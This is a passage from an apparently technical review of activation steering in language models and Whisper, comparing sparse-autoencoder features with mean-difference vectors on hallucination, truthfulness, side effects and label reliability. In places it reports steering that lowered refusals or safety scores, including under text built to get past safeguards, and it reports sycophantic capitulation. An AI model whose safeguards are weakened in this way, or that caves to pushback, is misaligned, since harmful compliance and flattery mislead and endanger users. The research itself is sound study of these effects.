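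The method first picks the 128 features whose activations best separate the two classes. It trains 50 classifiers on random subsets of the data and uses their average weights to shorten the list. The steering vector starts as the mean difference between the classes in feature space, restricted to the chosen features, and gradient descent then adjusts it. The main part of the loss is

‖z′ − μ⁺‖² − ‖z′ − μ⁻‖²

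where z′ is the steered list of feature activations, μ⁺ the average for the target class and μ⁻ the average for the other class. Multiplying this out gives −2z′·(μ⁺ − μ⁻) plus a constant, so this part of the loss only pushes the vector further along the mean difference it started from. Any change of direction has to come from the other two parts, a penalty for text that the language model finds unlikely and a penalty on the size of the entries.

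Training nevertheless seems to matter more than the choice of features. When He and colleagues left out the training in a test on film reviews, the model wrote a positive review 13.7% of the time, compared with 12.3% without steering and 63.2% with the full method. An ordinary mean difference reached 45.6% on the same task. The untrained SAE vector may have done worse only because it was too weak, since the method scales it to a fixed length.

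A fair test of the sparse autoencoder would compare it with a dense vector trained with the same loss, but He and colleagues didn't do this. In AxBench, training more than doubled a dense vector's score, so training could plausibly close a gap of 3 to 7 points. He and colleagues also tried steering strengths from 1 to 10 for SAE-SSV, but in describing the baselines they don't report the strengths used or any search over strengths.

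They then applied the trained vector to TruthfulQA but did not compare it with a dense baseline. False answers rose from 32.4% to 48.9%, and truthful answers fell from 57.8% to 9.8%. The remaining 41.3% were incoherent, repetitive or contradictory, up from 9.8%. These unusable answers therefore account for about two thirds of the drop in truthful answers, and coherent false answers account for the other third.

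### A test that steers towards truth

Sparse representation steering is the closest of these methods to what someone would want in practice. He et al. ran pairs of prompts, one favouring truthful answers and one favouring untruthful answers, through the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and recorded the features at layer 10. They labelled a feature truthful if its average activation was above zero on the truthful prompts and exactly zero on the others, and untruthful if the reverse was true. While the model writes, the method raises the truthful features and sets the untruthful ones to zero.

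This rule depends heavily on single examples. It rejects a feature that fires on every truthful prompt and one untruthful prompt, but keeps a feature that fires on one truthful prompt and nowhere else. Adding more pairs would remove any useful feature that fired on even one of the new untruthful prompts.

Both kinds of vector raised the truth score, which runs from −1 to 1. The score was 0.867 without steering, 0.940 with the difference between a single pair of prompts, 0.947 with a mean difference over many pairs, and 0.973 with sparse representation steering, the SAE method. The mean difference achieved about three quarters of the SAE method's gain. The remaining gap is 0.026, or about three answers out of 200 if the judge scored most answers close to 1 or −1. The unsteered model was already close to the maximum, which left little room to tell the methods apart.

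Evasive answers can also raise the truth score, so the comparison doesn't show that either vector helped the model recall facts. The SAE method caused fewer grammatical errors than the mean difference. Averaged over tests of safety, fairness and truthfulness, the model made 0.78 errors per hundred tokens without steering, 0.95 with the SAE method and 1.18 with the mean difference.

The search for the best steering strength covered 0 to 200 in steps of 10. Both methods may have been tested at the same number of settings, but neither vector was scaled to a standard length, so the same steps may not suit both.

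### Remembered facts against supplied facts

SAE methods have had some of their largest effects when a document contradicts what the model learned in training. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets, NQ-Swap and Macnoise, in which the correct answer in a passage has been replaced with a different one. It keeps only the questions where the model still gave the original answer, and counts steering as successful if the model switched to the replacement.

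They started from SPARE, an earlier method that ranks features by mutual information with the model's choice of source and edits a large batch of them in several layers. In Gemma 2 9B, they found that some single features worked better than the whole batch. Their method raises each of the top features separately, records which other features become more active, and favours features that many others activate. This left only 8 features for Gemma on Macnoise and 11 on NQ-Swap.

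On NQ-Swap, Gemma followed the altered passage in 69.5% of cases with SPARE and 79.3% with the smaller set. On Macnoise, the rates were 43.0% and 75.8%. The average rate across three models and both datasets rose from 56.7% to 66.8%, which Zhang and colleagues report as a relative gain of 18%. More than half of the total gain comes from Gemma on Macnoise, where they say SPARE edited the wrong layers.

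Zhang and colleagues did not test a dense steering vector, so their results can't be used to compare SAE features with a mean difference. Their other baselines were a second SAE method, worked examples in the prompt, and contrastive decoding, which changes the probabilities of the output tokens. Liu and colleagues included dense vectors in their test of knowledge conflicts, where combined SAE features outperformed the mean difference in Llama 2 7B but not in Gemma 2 2B.

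To succeed on these tests, a model also has to give a false answer. If a passage has been altered to say that the capital of Australia is Perth, the edit succeeds when it makes the model answer "Perth" instead of "Canberra". The datasets are built this way because the answer makes it easy to see whether the model used the passage or its memory, and the same edit would help a model whose memory is out of date and whose documents are correct. Zhang and colleagues state that they assume the model should follow the supplied evidence. The edit doesn't help the model tell a good document from a bad one. It also didn't improve the model's own knowledge, since Gemma's accuracy on MMLU was 69.6% with and without it.

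### Speech recognition

Hallucinations are easier to measure in speech transcription with Whisper than in most text tasks, because any transcript of a recording that contains only traffic or wind is a hallucination. For recordings of speech, researchers can compare the transcript with what the speaker said and calculate the word error rate. This rate shows how much an edit damages correct output, so researchers can tell when a low hallucination rate comes from a broken model.

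However, both Whisper studies identify hallucinations from Whisper's confidence scores rather than from the transcript. *AudioSAE* counts a noise clip as a hallucination if Whisper's estimated probability of no speech is below 50%. The later study counts it if that probability is below 60% or if Whisper's confidence in the words it produced is high. This broader rule, along with different recordings, helps explain why the unsteered hallucination rate for the same model is 37% in *AudioSAE* and 72.6% in the later study.

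In *AudioSAE*, the mean difference compared clips that Whisper mistook for speech with clips that it correctly rejected. For the SAE method, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the features to predict the same mistakes, then steered against the 100 features with the largest weights. The SAE method lowered the false positive rate, averaged over three sets of noise, from 0.37 to about 0.12 (the paper reports 0.11), and the mean difference lowered it to 0.22. The word error rate on English speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5% with the SAE method and to 5.3% with the mean difference.

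Some of the SAE method's advantage came from inserting the autoencoder, before any steering. Replacing Whisper's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions lowered the average false positive rate from 0.37 to 0.30, about a quarter of the total reduction. Most of this drop came from one dataset, where the rate fell from 0.51 to 0.36. Aparin and colleagues don't explain why reconstruction alone lowered the rate.

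The SAE method was also tuned more thoroughly, with 36 combinations of data, strength and number of features, compared with nine combinations of data and strength for the mean difference. The mean difference was tested only up to a strength of 3, where false positives were still falling and word errors had hardly changed, so a stronger vector might have done better. The SAE edit was too strong at 3. It nearly eliminated false positives, but the word error rate on real speech was 98.4%.

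The later study gives better evidence for the SAE method because it reports results for several layers and two languages. The table shows some of these results for Whisper small, with errors counted by word in English and by character in Chinese.

| Edit | Noise taken for speech | English errors | Chinese errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 3.5% | 27.0% |
| Mean difference, layer 12 | 65.6% | 3.5% | 33.0% |
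| Mean difference, layers 6, 9 and 12 | 40.6% | 5.0% | 39.7% |
| SAE features, layer 11 | 38.1% | 4.1% | 35.7% |
| SAE features, layer 12 | 14.1% | 4.5% | 93.0% |

The headline result is in the last row, where the edit cut hallucinations by four fifths but made Chinese transcripts nearly useless. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the Chinese transcripts suffered partly because the autoencoder wasn't trained on Chinese speech. The fairest comparison is between the two middle edits, the mean difference at three layers and the SAE features at layer 11. They reduce hallucinations by similar amounts, but the SAE edit causes fewer errors in both languages and on the study's other three speech tests. This comparison favors the SAE method, although the two rows were chosen after the results were known.

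In Whisper large-v3, the mean difference lowered the hallucination rate only from 86.9% to 82.4% and nearly doubled the English error rate, from 2.1% to 4.1%. The SAE features lowered the hallucination rate to 29.0% with an English error rate of 2.4%, but raised the error rate on the same Chinese test from 10.5% to 39.3%.

These results don't show that Whisper needs an edit that adapts to each recording. Aparin and colleagues raise or lower each chosen feature by a fixed multiple of its average activation. Because the decoder is linear, the steered activation is

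x′ = x̂ + αW_dec(s ∘ z̄)

where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, z̄ holds the average activations, and s is 1 or −1 for each chosen feature and 0 for the rest. The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The second term is the same for every recording, so it is a fixed steering vector like the mean difference. Researchers could add it to the original activation and avoid the errors of reconstruction, which on their own raised the Chinese error rate in Whisper small from 27.0% to 36.0%, averaged over layers.

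A classifier chose the SAE features, while the dense vector was a plain difference of averages. Neither study tested a dense probe direction, so the SAE method's advantage could come partly from using a classifier. The later study again tuned both strength and number of features for the SAE method, but only strength for the mean difference.

Every noise clip in the Whisper experiments has the same correct output, no text, so one fixed vector can push the model towards it on all of them. The results transfer poorly to factual questions because each question needs a different answer, which a fixed push towards silence can't supply. The closest equivalent in a language model is declining to answer, which Ferrando and colleagues achieved almost every time with a single feature for unknown entities.

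The recording also contains the evidence Whisper needs, since a clip of traffic noise has no voice in it. When a language model answers from memory, nothing in the question shows whether the model learned the fact correctly. An edit that makes Whisper rely more on the audio is therefore more like making a language model follow a supplied document than making it recall a fact.

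## Side effects and specificity

The Whisper experiments checked for damage by counting errors on real speech. An edit that makes some of a language model's answers more factual can do more kinds of harm. It can lower accuracy in other subjects, garble the text, change which requests the model refuses, or inflate its confidence. SAE features might do less of this harm than mean differences, which contain everything that differs on average between two sets of text.

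### Why one feature might disturb less

Suppose a mean difference consists of 3 units of a feature for errors and 1 unit each of 16 unrelated features, all at right angles. Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the unrelated features make up 64% of its squared length. Adding only the 3 units of the error feature would move the model just as far along the useful direction without changing the other 16 features. Zeroing the error feature would affect even less of the text, because it has no effect where the feature is inactive.

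Real decoder directions overlap, so adding the error feature also raises the readings along neighbouring features. The mean difference contains the same 3 units, but its other components may cancel some of this disturbance, because it is the difference between two average activations on real text. Adding a single feature may move the activation in a direction in which it never varies on real text.

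Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, measure the expected disturbance from an edit Δ as

ΔᵀΣΔ

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations h on ordinary text. The damage grows with the square of the edit's size, and is greatest along directions where activations are usually large. In Qwen2.5 14B, edits that did more damage by this measure left the model less accurate on each of six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

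Editing a feature that rarely fires tends to score low on this measure, but the measure doesn't account for how unusual the edited activation is. In the earlier two-dimensional example, x₁ has variance 4 and x₂ has variance 0.25. Moving one unit along x₁ scores 4 and is half a standard deviation, while moving one unit along x₂ scores only 0.25 but is two standard deviations. If both coordinates average zero, the edit with the lower score takes the activation further outside its usual range, where later layers may respond unpredictably, especially at high steering strengths.

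Even a moderate edit can have effects the feature's label doesn't suggest. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, steered Gemma 2 2B with each of the 16,384 features in a dictionary and recorded which features became more active in the text it wrote. One feature fires on the names of months, but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. The feature fires only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. The feature whose activity rose most had no clear meaning and was active on 45% of ordinary tokens.

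### Early tests of SAE features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. Accuracy on MMLU held up fairly well for all 29 at steering strengths between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range.

Some features had unintended effects even within the safe range. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. People who oppose abortion may also be more likely to oppose immigration in the text the model learned from, so these effects don't necessarily mean that the features are impure. If the two views are correlated in that text, a mean-difference direction for opposition to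 abortion would probably have a similar effect. Features for neutrality and multiple perspectives tended to lower bias in all nine categories tested, and the multiple perspectives feature did so without reducing accuracy on the bias test. Anthropic did not test dense steering vectors for comparison.

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found much more damage in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They looked at the features active during a single refusal, chose the one that most reliably made the model refuse unsafe requests, and clamped it to a high value. The table also shows attention steering, a different method that makes the model attend more to its safety instructions. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

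| Edit | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 63.8% | 69.1% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the three accuracy benchmarks, so refusals didn't cause the model's loss of accuracy. On MMLU, the model chose option C much more often than any other. Amplifying a philosophy feature could do even more damage, so the problem wasn't specific to refusal. In one case, this led the model to generate the claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Clamping a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B also cut MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%.

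These results show that editing one feature can affect much more than the intended behavior. The study didn't test a mean-difference direction, so the results don't establish that one would have done less damage. With the attention method, the model refused about as many unsafe requests as it did with the feature clamped to 10, and its scores fell slightly more on MMLU and GSM8K but less on TruthfulQA. Clamping is also a harsh edit here, because it holds the feature at a high value even while the model is solving a mathematics problem. SAE edits don't always reduce general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues used 8 to 11 features to make Gemma 2 9B follow supplied documents, and its MMLU accuracy didn't change.

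### Predicting side effects before an edit

If some features have fewer side effects than others, it would help to find them without testing each one. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to do this for 300 features in each of four models. Each test added one unit of a feature's decoder direction at the last token of short passages from Wikipedia. Duan then measured how consistently the edit changed the logits from one passage to another, and how widely it spread to features in a later layer:

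spread = n / E

where n is the average number of commonly active later features that changed by more than 0.05, and E is the average size of the change in the logits.

The predictors, which can be computed without steering, include how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features, how often the feature fires alongside others, and how strongly its direction would change the logits if it went straight to the output. A linear regression used them to predict the effects of features it hadn't been trained on. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of later features changed. It also compares the spread, on new passages, of features predicted to be clean and features predicted to be messy.

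| Model | Rank correlation | Spread, predicted clean | Spread, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.56 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The correlations are high enough to be useful, but they partly reflect the size of the edit's effect, since a feature with a larger overall effect will push more later features past the threshold. The two columns for spread correct for this. Choosing features by their predicted cleanliness reduced spread by 26% in Llama and 13% in GPT-2, but only 4% in Gemma, and the difference in Pythia may be due to chance.

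Crowding best predicted how many later features changed in GPT-2, while the direct effect on the logits was the best predictor in Pythia and Llama. Khan and colleagues found that crowded features often need less strength to change a model's refusals. Crowding may therefore make a feature easier to steer with but more likely to disturb others, so a feature with fewer side effects may need a stronger edit to have the same benefit.

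Duan measured changes in features, not behaviour, so steering with a feature that disturbs few others could still make the model worse at answering questions. The edits were also small and applied to only one token. In GPT-2, the advantage in spread was already weaker at twice the original strength, and edits meant to improve factual answers are often much stronger.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used mean differences to steer three models towards one behaviour at a time, and rated the models' text on 67 behaviours. On average, each steering vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A shift between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. This fits the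 concern that mean differences pick up general properties of the text along with the intended one.

Cosine similarity between two vectors predicted their side effects poorly, explaining at most 19% of the variation. This is partly because cosine similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects often differ. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

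Ong and colleagues got better predictions from

side effect ≈ (Wv)·r

where v is the steering vector, W is a linear map that predicts how a change in one layer reaches a later one, and r is a probe direction for the other behaviour. They learned W and r from unsteered text. Among the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

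The two studies can't show whether SAE features or mean differences have fewer side effects, because one counts changes in features and the other counts changes in behaviour. But the second study's method needs only a steering vector and unsteered text, so researchers could apply it to SAE decoder directions and compare both kinds of vector on the same behaviours.

### A truthful direction that left sycophancy alone

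An edit can also be too narrow. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked Gemma 3 4B questions from TruthfulQA, then challenged its answers with replies like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Steering with a truthful direction like the one in Inference-Time Intervention made the model's first and second answers more accurate, but barely changed how often it abandoned a correct answer.

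Steering with a separate direction, trained to detect these reversals, reduced them from 40.7% to 34.4% of initially correct answers in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama 3.2 3B. In Gemma, the truthful direction had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 with this direction, so it pointed only slightly away from sycophancy. Both directions came from probes on attention heads, so the result isn't direct evidence about mean-difference directions.

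Whether this makes the truthful direction specific depends on its purpose. Leaving the model's response to pushback unchanged is a good result if the goal is only better answers to single questions, but a failure if the goal is for the model to stay truthful under pressure. No measure of side effects would reveal that failure.

The samples were small. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would mean the sycophancy direction reduced reversals in Gemma from 35 of 86 correct answers to 31 of 90. A test this small could have missed a modest effect from the truthful direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) adds another reason for caution, as it found no direction that could reliably control whether two small models gave in to pushback.

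Other dense edits have been too broad. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) took Llama 3 8B's mean activation before it disagreed with a user and subtracted its mean activation before it agreed. Adding the resulting vector cut sycophantic agreement by 89%, but also cut agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by about 20%. A test that used only false statements would have missed this side effect, because the model almost never agreed with those even without steering.

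Much of this problem comes from the examples used to compute the vector. They contrasted agreement with disagreement, regardless of the reason, so the vector affected both sycophantic and genuine agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) computed separate mean differences for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattery. In three models, each vector changed its own behaviour with little effect on the other two. A mean difference can be quite specific if researchers choose the right contrast, but they have to know in advance which behaviours to separate.

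Edits aimed at factual accuracy have had side effects. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil et al., 2025) found that steering Llama 3 8B towards truthful answers also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) tested five dense methods against hallucination in three models and divided each method's benefit by the typical size of its side effects. The ratio was above 1 in only 2 of the 15 combinations of method and model, and negative in 4, where hallucination got worse. When the target was social bias, the ratio reached 8.7. Side effects also differed between models. Steering against one kind of hallucination shifted political answers to the left in a Gemma model and to the right in a Llama model.

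### Comparing side effects at equal gain

To find out which kind of vector is more specific, researchers should tune both to produce the same gain in factual accuracy on held-out questions, then compare their other effects. Comparing them at the same strength can give the wrong answer. For example, an SAE feature might do a third as much damage as a mean difference at a given strength but produce half the gain. If gain is proportional to strength, the feature needs twice the strength to match the mean difference's gain. If damage grows with the square of strength, as in the measure that Nguyen and colleagues use, doubling the strength quadruples the feature's damage, making it a third greater than the mean difference's.

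At equal gain, the comparison should cover at least these effects:

- **Unrelated knowledge.** Accuracy on subjects that the edit wasn't meant to affect, with gains and losses counted separately.
- **Fluency.** How natural and coherent the text is, including in long answers.
- **Refusals.** Whether the model declines more harmless questions or complies with more harmful ones.
- **Confidence.** Whether the model's probabilities still match how often it is right. Patel and colleagues' edit to Llama 3.1 8B raised confidence far more than accuracy.

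Ordinary test questions may not reveal all of steering's side effects. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé used dense vectors to make four models refuse fewer harmless requests. Steering with a mean-difference vector lowered the models' safety score on plainly harmful requests by no more than 8 points, but by 15 to 28 points when the researchers added text designed to get around the models' safeguards. Steering toward factual answers needs a similar test, for example with a user who insists on a false answer.

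Overall scores can also hide side effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes in fine-tuned models mostly suppressed unrelated answers, which the combined score didn't reveal.

| Study | Vectors compared | What was equal | Side effects measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soo and colleagues | Mean difference and single SAE features | Strength | Knowledge and prediction of ordinary text |
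| Chalnev and colleagues | Mean difference and single SAE features | Neither gain nor strength, as each vector had its best strength | Coherence |
| Sparse representation steering | Mean difference and many SAE features | Neither gain nor side effects | Grammatical errors |
| Whisper steering | Mean difference and many SAE features | Gain, roughly, for one pair of edits | Errors on real speech |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Dense vectors only | Gain | Knowledge and reasoning |

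None of these studies fully meets the standard for factual answers. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the first in the table, steered Gemma 2 2B towards topics and moods. With both methods, accuracy on MMLU stayed close to normal at strengths below 50 and fell sharply above that. The single features made the model worse at predicting ordinary text at lower strengths than the mean differences did. This suggests that the features were less specific, but Soo and colleagues didn't compare the damage at equal gain.

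Chalnev and colleagues scored each steering vector by multiplying ratings for the intended behaviour and for coherence, and took its best score across a range of strengths. Mean-difference vectors averaged 0.217 and single-feature vectors 0.129, and the mean difference scored higher on seven of nine topics. Because the score combines both ratings, it doesn't show which method gives more coherent text at the same level of the intended behaviour, but the results don't support the idea that steering with a single feature has fewer side effects.

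In the same study, the researchers measured how 50,000 steering vectors changed the autoencoder's features, fitted a linear model to the results, and used that model to design vectors that raise a chosen feature while changing the others as little as possible. These vectors averaged 0.360, well above both the mean differences and the decoder directions. An SAE may therefore be more useful for measuring and reducing side effects than for supplying ready-made steering vectors, although this test also used topics and moods, not factual questions.

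The results that favour SAE methods come from edits to many features at once. The two Whisper edits come closest to a comparison at equal gain, and the SAE features did less damage to real speech. Sparse representation steering produced a higher truth score and fewer grammatical errors than the mean difference. Weakening the SAE edit to match the mean difference's truth score would normally reduce its side effects further, but the two scores differed by only a few answers.

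## What can be read from a feature label or a mean-difference vector

Researchers found most of these side effects by steering a model and testing it. Predicting them from the vector would take less work. An SAE feature seems to make this possible because it comes with a label and examples of the text that activates it. A mean difference is only a list of numbers, and the best description of it is the set of examples used to compute it.

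Both descriptions concern the model's input text. To predict what the vector will do, an operator has to assume that it causes roughly what it detects. The artifact checks that Nourbakhsh and colleagues used have the same limit, since they show only what activates a feature.

With a mean difference, the operator can check the examples before editing anything. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that these vectors steer better when the differences within pairs point in similar directions and the two classes are well separated. Suppose two pairs have differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their cosine is 0.6, and their average, (2, 0), points in roughly the same direction as each of them. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the cosine is −0.8, and the average, (1, 0), is far from both directions. But this check doesn't show what a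 shared direction represents. If every true answer is longer than its false partner, the direction may mainly represent length.

### What a label leaves out

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone, at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this test is too narrow. They vary the strength in both directions, steer with several features at once, and compare the results with random directions that distort the activations equally. They call the full set of combinations a steering grid.

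One feature in Qwen3 1.7B fires most on phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so it was labelled as an AI self-disclaimer. The table shows how often the model gave such disclaimers when asked about itself, for example whether it was sentient. It also includes a second feature, labelled as humans creating art, and shows how often the answers contained philosophical words.

| Feature | What the percentage counts | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
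|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI self-disclaimer | Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Humans creating art | Answers with philosophical words | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

Strengthening the art feature makes the model's language more philosophical, much as an operator would expect, until the text starts to break down. But adding the disclaimer feature at a strength of 500 unexpectedly made disclaimers much rarer, and the model wrote in a musing, philosophical style instead. Some of this change happened because steering degraded the text. Only 12 of 96 answers at that strength had varied vocabulary and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

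A feature with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Subtracting it at a strength of 200 cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the label, and the text was about as varied as normal. It also made the model write as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6%. Nothing in the label indicated this effect, so the label was incomplete here but not wrong.

The same study shows that an operator can easily misjudge an edit after making it. Under strong steering with a Qwen feature for metaphysical questions, 88.9% of answers were loops or nonsense. Philosophical vocabulary fell to 1.4% in those tests, which an operator could mistake for a change of subject. In other cases, the usual automatic checks for loops and very short answers found no damage in text whose vocabulary was only about a third as varied as normal.

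Labels also failed to predict what happens when several features change together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at a strength of 500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but suppressing all three at that strength sometimes produced a recipe with meaningless codes in place of ingredients. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations equally and none of 360 for other sets of three features. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, suppressing one feature with an edit of the same total size did about as much damage as suppressing three, so the size of the edit alone may explain the result in that model. This matters for methods that edit many features at once, such as SAE-RSV, which uses descriptions to decide which features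 to add and which to subtract.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how often labels are misleading. They found no feature among the 50 top-ranked in Qwen whose effect changed cleanly with steering strength, but Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths needed to change its style. They wrote the labels from their own sample of model answers, and a wider range of text might have given better ones. The edits changed style, so the study doesn't show whether labels for factual errors fail in the same way.

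### One vector, several effects

Hewitt demonstrated a more extreme case of the same problem in November 2026. A single trained vector steered a model towards four tasks, one at each of four strengths, so an operator would need a different label for each strength. An operator also can't always predict what the sum of two vectors will do by combining their labels, because the sum of two of Hewitt's vectors steered the model towards a task unrelated to either.

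One objection is that such trained vectors are unnatural. Hewitt replies that an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is an odd object too, and he challenges anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely enough to exclude his vectors. The Qwen and Gemma features are perhaps a better answer, because nobody trained them to change their effect with strength, but two features from small models are not much evidence. Hewitt accepts that some directions may have one meaning, but he advises testing each edit thoroughly rather than counting on it.

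A feature's effect can also vary between prompts when the method of editing stays the same. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from many prompts in Gemma 2 2B and recorded the change in the logits each time. They then measured how consistent the changes were:

C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ) over all pairs of different prompts

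where Δᵢ is the change in all the logits for prompt i. If C is close to 1, removing the feature pushes the output the same way every time. If C is low, they test for other patterns, such as changes that vary along only a few directions.

They compared features involved in recalling which country a city is in with features involved in tasks that depend only on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed a random sequence earlier in the prompt. Few features in either group had one consistent effect. The country features' effects more often followed a pattern, but it usually involved several directions. The effects of the prompt-based features were mostly too scattered to describe simply.

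The features mattered even though their effects were scattered. In one task, the prompt assigns an arbitrary word to each set of trigger words, and the model has to spot the triggers in a list and give the assigned word. Removing nine features cut accuracy on this task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active ones left it at 93.6% on average. A copying feature might support whichever word the model is about to copy, so removing it would lower a different logit in each prompt. "Copying" would then be a correct label, but an operator couldn't use it to predict which words the edit would make more or less likely.

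An edit's effect can vary across prompts without harming factual accuracy, because different questions need different answers. But this variation means an operator can't judge the edit from a handful of prompts.

### Why a sparse autoencoder misreads a mean difference

Passing a mean difference through an SAE's encoder gives a list of active features, but their labels may not describe the vector. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) encoded a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, which they computed from 340 pairs of prompts in Gemma 2 2B. The two most active features were number 4888, at 95.0, and number 15603, at 36.3. The same two features were the most active, at 89.1 and 35.9, when they encoded a vector of zeros, which contains nothing to interpret.

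The cause is the encoder's bias, the constant it adds to each feature's reading. The model's activations contain a component that is the same for every text, and this component is strongly negative along feature 4888. The encoder offsets it with a bias of 86.2, so the total is normally close to zero. In a mean difference, the constant component cancels because both averages contain it. The encoder still adds 86.2, so the feature appears strongly active. Making the vector longer doesn't help, because it doesn't restore the missing component.

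A second problem is that a mean difference adds some features and subtracts others, but an SAE can't give a feature a negative activation. Of the features that fired on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts. The encoder sets these features to zero and may activate unrelated ones instead.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an SAE has a feature for guessing and a feature for legal language, with these decoder directions:

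d_guess = (1, 0)

d_legal = (−0.8, 0.6)

The guessing feature has an activation of 5 on false answers and 0 on true ones. The legal feature is inactive on both, and nothing else differs. The mean difference, true minus false, is therefore (−5, 0). If we ignore the bias and let the encoder measure each feature by its dot product with the decoder direction, it finds

guessing: −5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = −5, which it reports as 0

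legal language: −5 × (−0.8) + 0 × 0.6 = 4, which it reports as 4

The vector's only effect on the features is to reduce guessing, but the operator would conclude that it adds legal language. The reconstruction is also wrong, since 4 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−3.2, 2.4) points about 37 degrees away from the original vector. Mayne and colleagues found a real pair of features like this, with a cosine of −0.82. They suggest that these two problems may explain why reconstructed steering vectors often lost their effect in earlier studies.

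As a remedy, they propose encoding the positive and negative examples separately and then subtracting the feature activations. In the example, this correctly gives −5 for guessing and 0 for legal language. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. They leave testing this to future work and note that encoding two activations for each difference gives the SAE more chances to make errors.

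In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used SAEs to decompose steering vectors for 950 concepts and looked for the feature that matched each concept. The vectors came from four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The right feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. The features that the vectors did seem to match mostly concerned formatting and syntax. If Shukla passed the vectors directly through the encoder, the two problems that Mayne and colleagues describe could have hidden the right features. Shukla also found that the vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were almost perpendicular to the features for their concepts. The two problems can't explain this as easily, because the encoder's bias doesn't affect the angle between two vectors.

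### Describing a vector by its effects

Chalnev and colleagues avoid both problems, because their measure of side effects encodes the text that a steered model writes instead of the steering vector:

y = average f on steered text − average f on unsteered text

The encoder receives activations from text, as it did in training, and entries of y can be negative. The method works for any vector, including a mean difference, and it can show effects that you wouldn't expect from a label. For example, steering with a feature that fires on "say" increased the activity of a feature for "hello".

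Measuring one vector this way took 896 short passages. The linear model that Chalnev and colleagues fitted to their measurements predicts the effects of a new vector without this work:

ŷ = vM + b

Here v is the steering vector, M has one column for each feature, and b holds the changes that the model predicts whatever the vector. They then used this to design a vector that raises a chosen feature j, a method they call SAE-targeted steering, or SAE-TS:

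s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

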